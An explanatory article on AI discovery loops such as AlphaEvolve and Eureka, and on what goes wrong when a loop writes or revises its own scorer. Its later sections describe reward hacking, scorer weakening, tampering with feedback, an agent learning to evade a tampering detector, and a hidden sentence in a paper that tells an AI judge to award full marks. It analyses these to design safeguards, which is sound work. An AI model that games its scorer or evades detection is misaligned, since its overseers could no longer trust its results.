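# AI discovery systems that write the metric they optimize

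## What a discovery loop is and who writes its scorer

AI discovery systems search for new programs, molecules, proofs or papers by running a discovery loop, which repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them and keeps the best. The solver is the part of the loop that produces candidates, today usually a large language model (LLM). The scorer is the code, learned model or AI judge that scores each candidate. Papers also call it an evaluator, a grader or a metric. The scorer only approximates the goal, which is what people want from the search.

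AlphaEvolve, a well-known discovery loop that Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, is a coding agent that improves an algorithm by editing its code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines and used millions of LLM samples. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. It works only on problems whose solutions a machine can grade, which rules out any that need experiments done by hand.

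### One turn of the loop

In one problem from the AlphaEvolve paper, the goal is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

The scorer for this problem is short. A packing consists of 26 centres (xᵢ, yᵢ) and 26 positive radii rᵢ. Circle i lies inside the square if rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ. Circles i and j do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least rᵢ + rⱼ, and the code tests this for all 325 pairs. The score is the sum of the radii if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *EvoAlloc* (2026), which uses the same problem, also has a deterministic evaluator with no language model.

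A person can get quite far with pencil and paper. Twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 fit in a 5 × 5 grid, and their radii add up to 2.5. A 26th circle of radius 0.041 fits in the gap between four of them, which brings the total to 2.541. The best known packing before AlphaEvolve had a sum of 2.634, and AlphaEvolve found one with 2.635.

Suppose a simple program that prints the grid packing is already in the loop's database. One turn then goes like this:

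1. The controller, an ordinary program that runs the loop, draws a parent from the database, here the grid program. It also draws a few other past programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from the parent's code, the other programs, their scores, and whatever instructions or background the user has supplied.
3. The LLM replies with an edit, in the form of blocks that pair a piece of the existing code with the code to put in its place. For the circles, the edit might pass the grid to a numerical optimizer that shifts the centres and enlarges the radii.
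4. The controller applies the edit, which yields a child program.
5. The scorer runs the child, collects the 26 circles, tests them and returns a number.
6. The controller stores the child in the database with its score.

High-scoring programs then become the starting points for later edits. A loop that edits only its current best program tends to get stuck, so AlphaEvolve's database borrows from evolutionary methods that keep several separate populations, or the best program of each of several types. A program that scores slightly worse but works differently can then still be developed further. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a simpler loop that fits in a single Python script, makes one LLM call per turn, and keeps only the current best program, with no database.

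The edits can change the approach as well as the numbers. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes two families of circle-packing programs that the LLM moves between. One places equal-sized circles in rows of, for example, 6, 5, 6, 5 and 4. The other uses an optimizer from the scientific library scipy to adjust the layout.

The loop usually evolves a program that searches for packings, and so improves the packings only indirectly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) call this "search mode" in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Each program gets a fixed time budget, and its score is the score of the best object it finds in that time, so one slow LLM call can lead to millions of fast trials. For example, the evolved program printed in *EvoAlloc* starts from five layouts, moves the centres at random while gradually settling on better positions, and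 then computes the best radii for the final centres. That last step is a linear program, an optimization problem with an efficient exact solution, because the boundary and overlap rules are both linear in the radii once the centres are fixed. The program returns whichever of the five results has the largest sum of radii.

So this program computes its own sum of radii, which is easy to confuse with the scorer's. The program uses its own sum to choose among its attempts. The scorer's sum is the selection signal, the number or verdict that determines whether a candidate (or, in some systems, a new scorer) stays in the loop. If the program's sum is wrong, the program chooses badly and its score drops, but the loop has no similar correction for a mistake in the selection signal. However carefully the user describes the goal in the prompt, the description only influences what the LLM proposes,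 not which candidates stay.

### Goodhart's law

The problem with selecting hard on a stand-in for the goal is known as Goodhart's law, a term from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked as targets.

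Charles Goodhart, a British economist, commented on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year. Goodhart's law, in its original form, holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control it. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a short first-person account on a central-banking blog, Goodhart describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

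Neither wording explains why the measure fails, and a builder needs to know, because different causes call for different repairs. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model someone who cannot observe the goal G keeps every state whose proxy M exceeds some threshold. They mention evolutionary selection, in which each generation grows out of the states selected in the last one, as an important case of the same pressure, and that is close to a description of a discovery loop. They distinguish four variants, which for the circles look like this:

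- *Regressional*: selecting for the score also selects for the errors in it, so if the scorer rounds each radius to two decimals before adding, the winner is probably a packing whose radii happened to round upward.
- *Extremal*: the search reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a scorer forgives tiny overlaps, which hardly matters for loose packings but adds up in the tightest ones, where circles touch almost everywhere.
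- *Causal*: whoever runs the optimization acts on the score without acting on the goal, for instance by multiplying all radii by 1.1 after the overlap test, which raises the total and moves no circle.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with different aims breaks the relationship, as when an LLM trained to get high scores finds that the scorer adds every radius on the list but tests only the first 26 circles, and appends more.

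In the rounding example, 26 errors of up to 0.005 each can add as much as 0.13 to a score, far more than the improvement on the record, which was about 0.001. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the optimization gets stronger, and tests on ordinary cases give little warning.

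The harm an imperfect scorer does depends on how its errors are distributed. In a simple model, the score is M = G + ξ, where G is the candidate's goal value and ξ is the error. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, a candidate with score M has an expected goal value of M · σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_ξ), where σ²_G and σ²_ξ are the variances. With equal variances, a candidate that scores 10 has an expected goal value of 5. A higher score still means a better candidate on average, so more searching still helps. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model with other error distributions. It finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, M and G are negatively correlated among the top scores, where picking a higher score tends to mean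 picking a worse candidate.

Errors caused by bugs in scoring code look more like the power law than the bell curve. If the circle scorer had no overlap test, nearly every sensible packing would still get the right score. But 26 circles of radius 0.5, all centred on the middle of the square, would pass every remaining test and score 13, about five times the record. Such a packing is an exploit, meaning a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the scorer and does not serve the goal. The missing test does no harm unless the search tries an exploit, but after trying one even once, the search will breed new candidates from it. Georgiev and colleagues encountered several exploits in their AlphaEvolve experiments.

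### Three arrangements for writing the scorer

In the circle problem, the scorer can match the goal very closely because the problem's rules translate almost word for word into code. Few goals translate this directly, so someone or something has to decide what the code should measure. Discovery systems differ in who decides and when.

In the oldest arrangement, which AlphaEvolve uses, a person writes the scorer and it stays fixed while the search runs. Novikov and colleagues require the user to supply a function, by convention named "evaluate", that maps a solution to one or more numbers. The user also adds special comments to mark which blocks of code the LLM may edit, and in the paper's example the evaluate function is outside those blocks. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a later application to code that computes on encrypted data, a human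 programmer configures the evaluator before the loop starts. Google Cloud's later *Overview of AlphaEvolve* also refers to user-specified evaluation metrics.

AlphaEvolve users can add grades from a separate LLM to the scorer for qualities that are hard to write as code, such as how simple a program is. The user decides whether to include this AI judge, and the search does not rewrite it. A discovery loop can, however, rewrite measures inside the program it evolves while the outer scorer stays fixed. When AlphaEvolve searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, the code it evolved included a loss function, the quantity the program tries to minimize, and AlphaEvolve changed it heavily. The evaluator outside that code still counted how many multiplications the resulting method needed, after rounding its entries to whole or half numbers so that the method was exact.

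"Fixed" here means fixed during a run. People do revise their scorers between runs, and this can take a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues put the average preparation time for one mathematical problem at no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that steered the system towards valid solutions. Avoiding this work is much of the appeal of handing the scorer to a model.

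The smallest step in that direction is to have a model write the scorer once, before the search, and then leave it unchanged. The user types the sentence about 26 circles, an LLM turns it into an evaluate function, and the loop then runs exactly as before. This is a case of freezing, which means holding the scorer fixed for a stretch of the search so that all candidates in that stretch are scored the same way. Here the scorer is frozen for the entire search, so a packing that scores 2.60 on the first day is comparable with one that scores 2.63 on the last. However, any mistake in the scorer also lasts for the entire search. If the model leaves out the overlap test, packings with overlapping circles can get high scores in every generation, although a person who reads the function before the search starts would probably catch the omission in something as short as the circle scorer.

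The remaining arrangement lets the loop revise its scorer while it searches. Systems of this kind appeared in 2025 and 2026. One of them, *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), starts the circle problem with an incomplete scorer and repairs the scorer during the search. To do this, it relies on a trusted check, a source of judgment that the loop cannot edit. The check can be human labels, a laboratory test or a locked verifier, and papers also call it an anchor or an oracle. A loop that revises its scorer can still freeze it for shorter stretches and make revisions only between them.

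Once the loop can revise its scorer, scores can rise without better packings. For example, the loop might propose a circle scorer without the overlap test and adopt it because scores go up. This is scorer weakening, a change to the scorer that raises scores without any gain toward the goal. The loop makes the change openly, through the channel that the designers built for revisions, and the change need not involve any intent to cheat. Tampering, by contrast, means interfering with the scorer's running code, inputs or records. A circle-packing program would be tampering if it overwrote its own stored score with 100 while the scorer was running it. Tampering doesn't require permission to revise anything, so it can also happen to a scorer that a person wrote and meant to keep fixed, if the candidate program runs where it can reach the scorer's files or memory.

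## What changes when the loop also chooses its scorer

A loop can raise its scores without serving the goal by exploiting a fixed scorer, weakening the scorer, or tampering with it. Each leaves different evidence for an inspector. After an exploit, the scorer is unchanged, and its flaw was there before the search began. After weakening, the loop runs a different scorer from the one it started with, which it adopted by the rules. After tampering, the scorer's source code may look untouched, but the score in the database differs from what that code would have returned without interference.

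The difference between an exploit and tampering can be small. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, an AlphaEvolve user describes a candidate program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. If the candidate only returned such a list, this was an exploit, because the scorer ran as written and its author had not thought to check the type of the returned object. If the candidate replaced the length function in memory it shared with the scorer, this was tampering. A stricter output check would stop the exploit, but the tampering would be a reason to run the candidate and the scorer in separate processes.

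*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction. It defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and excludes the "gaming" of an unchanged reward function. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases by what the model exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the judge's weaknesses, or the surrounding tests and logs. A scorer revision that the loop had permission to make fits none of these classes well. The closest match in the survey is co-adaptation, in which a model and its evaluator adjust to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

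Exploits can arise without an adversary and build up over many rounds. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a benchmark with a time limit. The true score counts the tasks a program would eventually solve, while the measured score counts only those it solves in time. For example, a slow program might be able to solve all ten tasks in a benchmark, but only two within the limit. If its successor solves one of the slow tasks in time but can no longer solve another at all, the loop accepts it because the measured score rises to 3, even though the true score falls to 9. After four such steps, the measured score has tripled to 6 and the true score has dropped from 10 to 6. Rescoring the programs with a longer time limit would expose the loss.

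In that example the time limit never changes, so the search can find the scorer's flaws but cannot add to them. A loop that also revises its scorer, and keeps the revisions that bring higher scores, selects for flaws in the scorer as well as for good candidates. Dropping a test raises scores at once, without the work of finding a better candidate. *DecoEvo* (2026), by Chen, Song and colleagues, points out that the total score does not show whether the solver got better or the scorer got easier. Builders increasingly face this problem. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 318 papers on self-evaluation, 82% of them posted in 2026, and reports that the field has begun to improve evaluators with the loops those evaluators supervise.

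### The effect in numbers

The simple model from the previous section, M = G + ξ with normal errors, shows how large the effect can be. In this example, the true value G has a standard deviation of 1 and the error ξ has a standard deviation of 0.5. The loop draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Real loops generate new candidates from their winners, so the example covers only a single round.

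Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and spread √1.25 ≈ 1.118. The winner's expected score is this spread times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. That expected maximum is the integral n∫xΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x)dx, where φ is the density and Φ the cumulative distribution; *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it by (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for n = 1,000. The winner's expected score is therefore 3.24 × 1.118 ≈ 3.62.

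By the formula from the previous section, a candidate's expected true value is here 1/1.25 = 0.8 times its score, so the winner is worth 3.62 × 0.8 ≈ 2.90 on average, 0.72 less than its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this shortfall. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. This is also the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

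A lucky score can also stall the search. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined SkillOpt-Lite, a method that evolves an AI agent's written skills, in a setting where each new version got a single validation run. Occasionally an ordinary version scored unusually high by luck, for example 80%, and became the version that later ones had to beat. Later versions could not beat that score, and the search stopped improving within four rounds.

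So far the scorer has been fixed. Suppose the loop can now replace it with a scorer whose errors have spread 2, and keeps whichever scorer yields the higher top score. Under the new scorer, the scores have variance 1 + 4 = 5 and spread √5 ≈ 2.236, so the winner scores 3.24 × 2.236 ≈ 7.25. The winner's expected value is a fifth of its score, or 1.45. The loop adopts the new scorer because 7.25 exceeds the old top score of 3.62, and the expected value of its winner drops by half.

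| Scorer | Error spread | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Original | 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| Noisier | 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| Most lenient of 20, otherwise like the original | 0.5 | 5.49 | 2.90 |

This pattern doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. With an error spread of s, the winner's score is 3.24 × √(1 + s²) and its value is 3.24 / √(1 + s²). A larger s raises the score and lowers the value, so ranking scorers by top score exactly reverses their ranking by usefulness. More search is a poor remedy. With a million candidates instead of a thousand, the noisier scorer's winner would have a value of about 2.2, still less than that of the winner the original scorer finds among a thousand.

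The last row of the table shows the effect of leniency alone. The loop chooses among 20 scorers that are identical except for a constant b, which each scorer adds to every score. The constants are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, so all 20 scorers rank the same candidate first. But the loop picks the scorer with the largest b, and the expected maximum of 20 draws is 1.87. The reported score therefore rises from 3.62 to 5.49, while the value stays at 2.90.

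A constant like this is harmless as long as the loop rescores everything. If old scores stay in the database, the old winner can be displaced by any new candidate that the lenient scorer rates and the original scorer would have put above 3.62 − 1.87 = 1.75. A candidate at that threshold is worth about 1.40. To distinguish changes in the system from changes in the evaluator, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends rescoring saved versions of the system with different versions of the evaluator. Here the old winner would get 5.49 from the lenient scorer, so the entire gain came from the change of scorer.

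Both effects disappear if the loop chooses its scorer by an outside criterion. Suppose a trusted check has measured the true value of some candidates, and the loop keeps the scorer whose scores correlate best with those values. The expected correlation is 1/√(1 + s²), or 0.89 for the original scorer and 0.45 for the noisier one, so the loop keeps the original. Adding a constant does not change a correlation, so the lenient scorers gain no advantage either. Thirty measured candidates are enough for the original scorer to come out ahead well over 99 times in 100. The gap between 3.62 and 2.90 remains because it comes from searching with an imperfect scorer, not from choosing one.

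*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces its evaluator only if the new one does better on a held-out set of ground-truth labels. The paper also shows that if each evaluator's estimated quality is within η of its true quality, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than its predecessor. But a loop that tries very many evaluators on a small set will start to select for luck on that set, which makes large errors among the estimates more likely.

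The model predicts only mild harm because it assumes normally distributed errors. In the experiments with learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the true reward rose and then fell, so either real errors violate the model's assumptions or some other Goodhart effect is at work. The thick-tailed errors described in the previous section can do far more harm. In the worst case that *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs, the expected goal value falls without limit even though the errors average zero. A loop that picks scorers by top score is likely to drift towards scorers with such errors, since rare, enormous errors produce the highest top scores.

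### Judging a new scorer by the current one

Without a trusted check, the loop could still use its current scorer to judge a proposed replacement. The theory for this comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent corresponds to the solver, and its reward function corresponds to the scorer.

Everitt and colleagues study an agent whose reward function can change while it acts, either because the user corrects it or because the agent interferes. A standard agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times, where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. It can therefore increase the sum by causing a change to a reward function that assigns higher rewards. The proposed remedy, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying agents, is current-reward evaluation.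 At time k, the agent simulates possible futures and evaluates them all with its current reward function, R(S_t; Θ_k). Switching later to a reward function that assigns higher rewards to the same states then adds nothing to the plan's value.

The running example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change which objects are rewarded by moving onto certain other squares. An optimal standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. With current-reward evaluation, the outcome depends on how the agent plans. If it takes into account that it would pursue diamonds once corrected, it avoids the user, keeps its wrong reward function and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it would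 stay in control whatever happens to the reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds.

These results hold under three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for instance, an agent can win others' cooperation by visibly changing its reward function.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. Only the agent that anticipates its successors needs this assumption.
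- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force later.

Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward function, so current-reward evaluation does not protect against exploits of the current scorer.

In the numerical model, the idea works well in one direction. The loop adopts a new scorer only if the current scorer rates that scorer's winner above the current winner. The noisier scorer's winner has a true value of 1.45, and the original scorer, whose errors are independent, gives it about 1.45 on average. That is far below the current winner's score of 3.62, so the loop rejects the noisier scorer. It also rejects a lenient scorer, which picks the same winner and so doesn't raise the score.

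If the loop starts with the noisy scorer, it rejects the accurate one, even though switching would be an improvement. The accurate scorer's winner is worth 2.90, and the noisy scorer gives it about 2.90 on average, compared with 7.25 for its own winner. If the candidates were fixed and the scoring errors repeated each time, the loop would reject every proposed scorer, like the agent that keeps gathering rocks, because the current winner by definition has the highest current score.

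Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people whose preferences an AI system can change, such as Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already is one when the system learns his preferences, a system that optimizes those initial preferences will keep him that way and pull him back if he starts to change. They call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, since he may repeat the preference that the system has preserved. Judging each step by Bob's preferences at that step can instead reward the system for changing him. In their example, converting him loses 100 points once and then gains 100 points per step, so over a long enough period the best policy is always to convert him. They compare eight objectives, and each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is so cautious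 that doing nothing is often the only optimal choice.

They write about people, but a loop with no outside criterion has the same two options. It can judge a revision by its current scorer, which tends to preserve that scorer's flaws, or by the new scorer, which risks accepting a weaker one. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative called uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent's actions cannot change which reward function it expects to end up with. The agent might, for example, treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown intended reward. This resembles choosing a scorer by a trusted check and has a comparable weakness. The designer must specify how the feedback relates to what the user wants, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss valid corrections.

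### Decoupled approval

Another approach, for agents that may be able to corrupt their feedback, is to change which action the feedback is about. In ordinary training, the agent acts and is then rated on that action. If the action was to press a button that adds 10 to every rating, the agent learns that pressing the button is good. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability. The agent carries out the first, asks the overseer how much they approve of the second, and learns only about the second. Pressing the button still adds 10, but the bonus goes to whichever action the agent asked about, so pressing the button gains no advantage over other actions.

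The algebra is short. Let k be the action that the agent asks about in state s, δ(s, k) the overseer's honest approval, and c the corruption caused by the action it carried out. The learning step is proportional to (δ(s, k) + c)∇log π(k|s), where π is the policy and ∇ the gradient with respect to its parameters. The agent drew the two actions independently, so the expected step splits into

E[δ(s, k)∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)].

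The last factor is zero for any policy because the probabilities of the actions always sum to 1. The expected step is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted feedback.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can tamper with it by pushing the blocks. An agent trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes and had an average return of 1.0. With decoupled approval, an agent trained with policy gradients tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as an agent with secure rewards, and had an average return of 13.7, compared with 14.8 for the agent with secure rewards. An agent trained with Q-learning and decoupled approval tampered in 12%. Part of the improvement came from approval alone, since agents that asked for approval of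 the action they actually took tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, although the runs differed little for most agents.

A tampering detector becomes another scorer that an agent can exploit when its output feeds into the agent's reward. The researchers trained a neural network to detect tampering and penalized the standard agent whenever the network fired. The detector caught all tampering by a separate agent that had not trained against it. But the standard agent learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector strongly enough to end the episode.

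The proof for decoupled approval assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the agent asks about. This assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only when the agent asks about those same actions. An example would be a scientific paper with a hidden sentence that tells an AI judge to give full marks. In the numerical model, the assumption holds for the 20 lenient scorers, which add a constant to every candidate's score, but not for the noisier scorer, whose errors favour some candidates over others. The theory also assumes that the overseer can foresee what an action will lead to and approves accurately. In the experiment, the approval came from a network trained with access to the true rewards, and a human overseer would rarely do as well.

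A further obstacle is that a discovery loop usually has to run a program to score it. When the score is a measured running time, the loop cannot run one program and score another. Decoupling suits proposals that someone can judge before they take effect, such as a change to the scorer, which a reviewer outside the loop can read before the loop installs it.

### Four things "separate" can mean

Builders often say they keep the solver and the scorer separate. They may mean separate write access, information, selection signals or models, and a system can separate any one of these without separating the others.

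Separate write access means that the solver and its candidates cannot change the scorer's code, files or stored results. This stops tampering if the barrier holds, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable. Separate write access does nothing against exploits, which leave the scorer unchanged. Whether it stops weakening depends on who approves revisions. If the approver is a script that accepts whatever raises the score, the loop can weaken its scorer without editing a protected file itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* argues for separating the power to approve an update from the ability to propose one, and for leaving changes to evaluators under an authority that those changes cannot alter or replace.

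A builder can instead limit the information available to the solver and to the model that rewrites the scorer. If the solver never sees the scorer's code or test cases, it cannot write a candidate aimed at a particular gap. This makes exploits rarer but doesn't rule them out, because every returned score carries some information about the scorer, and picking the highest score favors overrated candidates even when the solver has no such information. The 1,000 candidates in the numerical model were drawn blindly, yet the winner's score overstated its value by 0.72. A model that rewrites the scorer without seeing the current candidates or their scores has less opportunity to tailor the new scorer to them. But if the loop then keeps the version that gives the highest top score, it still selects for leniency.

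With separate selection signals, the loop selects candidates by their scores but selects scorers by another criterion, such as agreement with trusted labels. This is the separation that removed both effects in the numerical model, and the only one of the four that removes a weaker scorer's advantage. It protects only against flaws that the outside criterion can detect. If the labelled candidates are all ordinary, a scorer can agree with every label and still score unusual candidates wrongly. Candidates can also still exploit the chosen scorer, and a candidate that can write to the file of trusted labels can defeat the separation by changing them.

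A loop can use one LLM, the solver, to propose candidates and another to score them. The benefit is clearest when the loop also trains the solver. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) points out that a scorer changes along with the solver if it shares the solver's updated parameters or if the loop refits it. A separate model with frozen weights avoids this, though it may still be a poor judge. The survey reports that the strongest judges reached 62.9% to 72% accuracy on fixed outputs, and that reward models fell to nearly chance level on pairs unlike their training data. The two models may also have learned the same biases from shared training data, in which case the scorer overlooks mistakes the solver tends to make.

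Using separate models for the solver and the scorer does not remove the incentive to weaken the scorer. The numerical model contains no LLM, yet its loop still picks the worse scorer. A loop whose solver and scorer come from different companies will favour lenient scorers just as a single-model loop would, if it keeps changes to either one when the total score rises. DecoEvo does the reverse, using one frozen model for every role but separate selection signals.

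## Deciding how much of the scorer a model may write

Letting a model write the scorer risks scorer weakening, so a builder needs a reason to do it. The usual reason is that people often cannot state the right objective in advance. Most people would recognize a robot doing a backflip, or a racing driver who wins and still drives fairly, but few could express either as a formula. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) uses both as examples of goals that are easy to describe and hard to quantify. Even specialists have trouble. In a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023), 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal.

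In the experimental sciences, the objective often becomes clear only during the search. A chemist looks at the best molecules so far, notices that they would be impossible to make, and adds a term for ease of synthesis. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing objectives and their weights is itself a search problem, and that a search with fixed objectives exploits whatever the first draft left out. In one of the paper's tests, a system designed chemical plants to separate two liquids, with product purity as its only objective. Its designs achieved the purity but included equipment that did nothing for the separation, because the objective didn't penalize extra equipment.

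This is an argument for revising scorers, but people can do that without a model, as AlphaEvolve's users do between runs. Delegating the revision to a model saves them labour. A builder can also delegate only part of the work, so it helps to ask of any design what the model cannot change.

### Eureka: model-written rewards and a fixed fitness function

A robot hand learning to turn a cube has a success check that returns 1 if the cube ends up in the right orientation and 0 otherwise. But a hand that starts with random movements almost never gets a 1, so it has little to learn from. Programmers so far have solved this by writing a denser reward function that also rewards partial progress, such as bringing the fingertips closer to the cube. Eureka (2023) has a language model, originally GPT-4, write this function.

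Eureka keeps the reward function R separate from the fitness function F, which measures how well a trained robot does the task. If A(R) is the policy that reinforcement learning produces from R, Eureka searches for the R that maximizes F(A(R)). The reward functions are the loop's candidates and F is its scorer, although each reward function also acts as a scorer for the policy that trains on it. The search has five steps:

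1. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward code, and writes 16 reward functions. Some may crash, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward function that runs.
3. F scores each policy.
4. Eureka puts the best reward function back into the prompt, together with a log of how F and each term of the reward changed during training.
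5. The model writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats for five iterations.

Eureka does five such runs per environment, or 400 reward functions. In one revision for a robot hand, the model made the rotation term steeper, replaced the term for fingertip distance, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The log in step 4 matters because F alone doesn't show which term to fix. Without the values of the separate terms, the average normalized score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

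Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The comparison used F, which Eureka had also used to select its rewards, so the figures measure how well it optimized F. However, the training settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmark's designers had tuned the settings for those rewards.

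Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones. A few correlated negatively and still did much better than the human-written rewards on F. A reviewer who judged the code by comparing it with a human-written reward might well have rejected some of the best versions.

The model could not change F, the simulator or the training algorithm. It could write a very generous reward function, but that would not help, because Eureka selects on fitness rather than on the reward a policy collects. A function that rewards useless behaviour produces a policy with low fitness, and Eureka drops the function. Because training and selection use separate signals, the model can write all of the reward code without being able to weaken the test that the code must pass.

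*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) delegates less to the model. A language model writes the terms of the reward, but a numerical optimizer sets the weights, because language models are poor at tuning numbers. The optimizer fits a statistical model to the weights it has tried and uses it to pick the next ones to test in simulation. The system also discards duplicate drafts before any training, which saves simulation time. On 35 tasks, it produced better rewards than earlier methods, including Eureka, with less computation. Dividing the work this way mainly improves efficiency, since the system still selects rewards by training with them in simulation.

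### How model-written rewards fail

Without a fitness function to weed them out, many model-written rewards are bad. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. Ten steps were worth as much as a typical one-off bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key, and the agent could keep taking steps for as long as the episode lasted. It learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. In the other common failure, the model misread the environment's interface, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

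The table shows the average percentage of episodes in which the agent completed the task, over ten training runs. "First draft" is a single model-written reward, and "refined" is the result of up to three rounds of revision.

| Task | No added reward | First draft | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
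| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without any model-written reward. On DoorKey-8×8, the 58.3% had a standard deviation of 47 points, because most first drafts either worked well or failed almost completely. When the researchers trained agents on five reward functions with five random seeds each, the choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on this task, so retraining with a bad draft would not fix the result.

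In the refinement rounds, the agent trains for 500 episodes and a script compares its reward with its success rate, which comes from the environment. If the average reward exceeds 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, the script warns the model about possible reward hacking. The warnings account for only part of the gains. Success on KeyCorridor reached 11.5% when the feedback was only the raw numbers, and 70.7% when it also included a fixed list of common mistakes. Choosing the best of three independent drafts after short training runs is simpler and also did well on DoorKey-8×8, reaching 92.3%.

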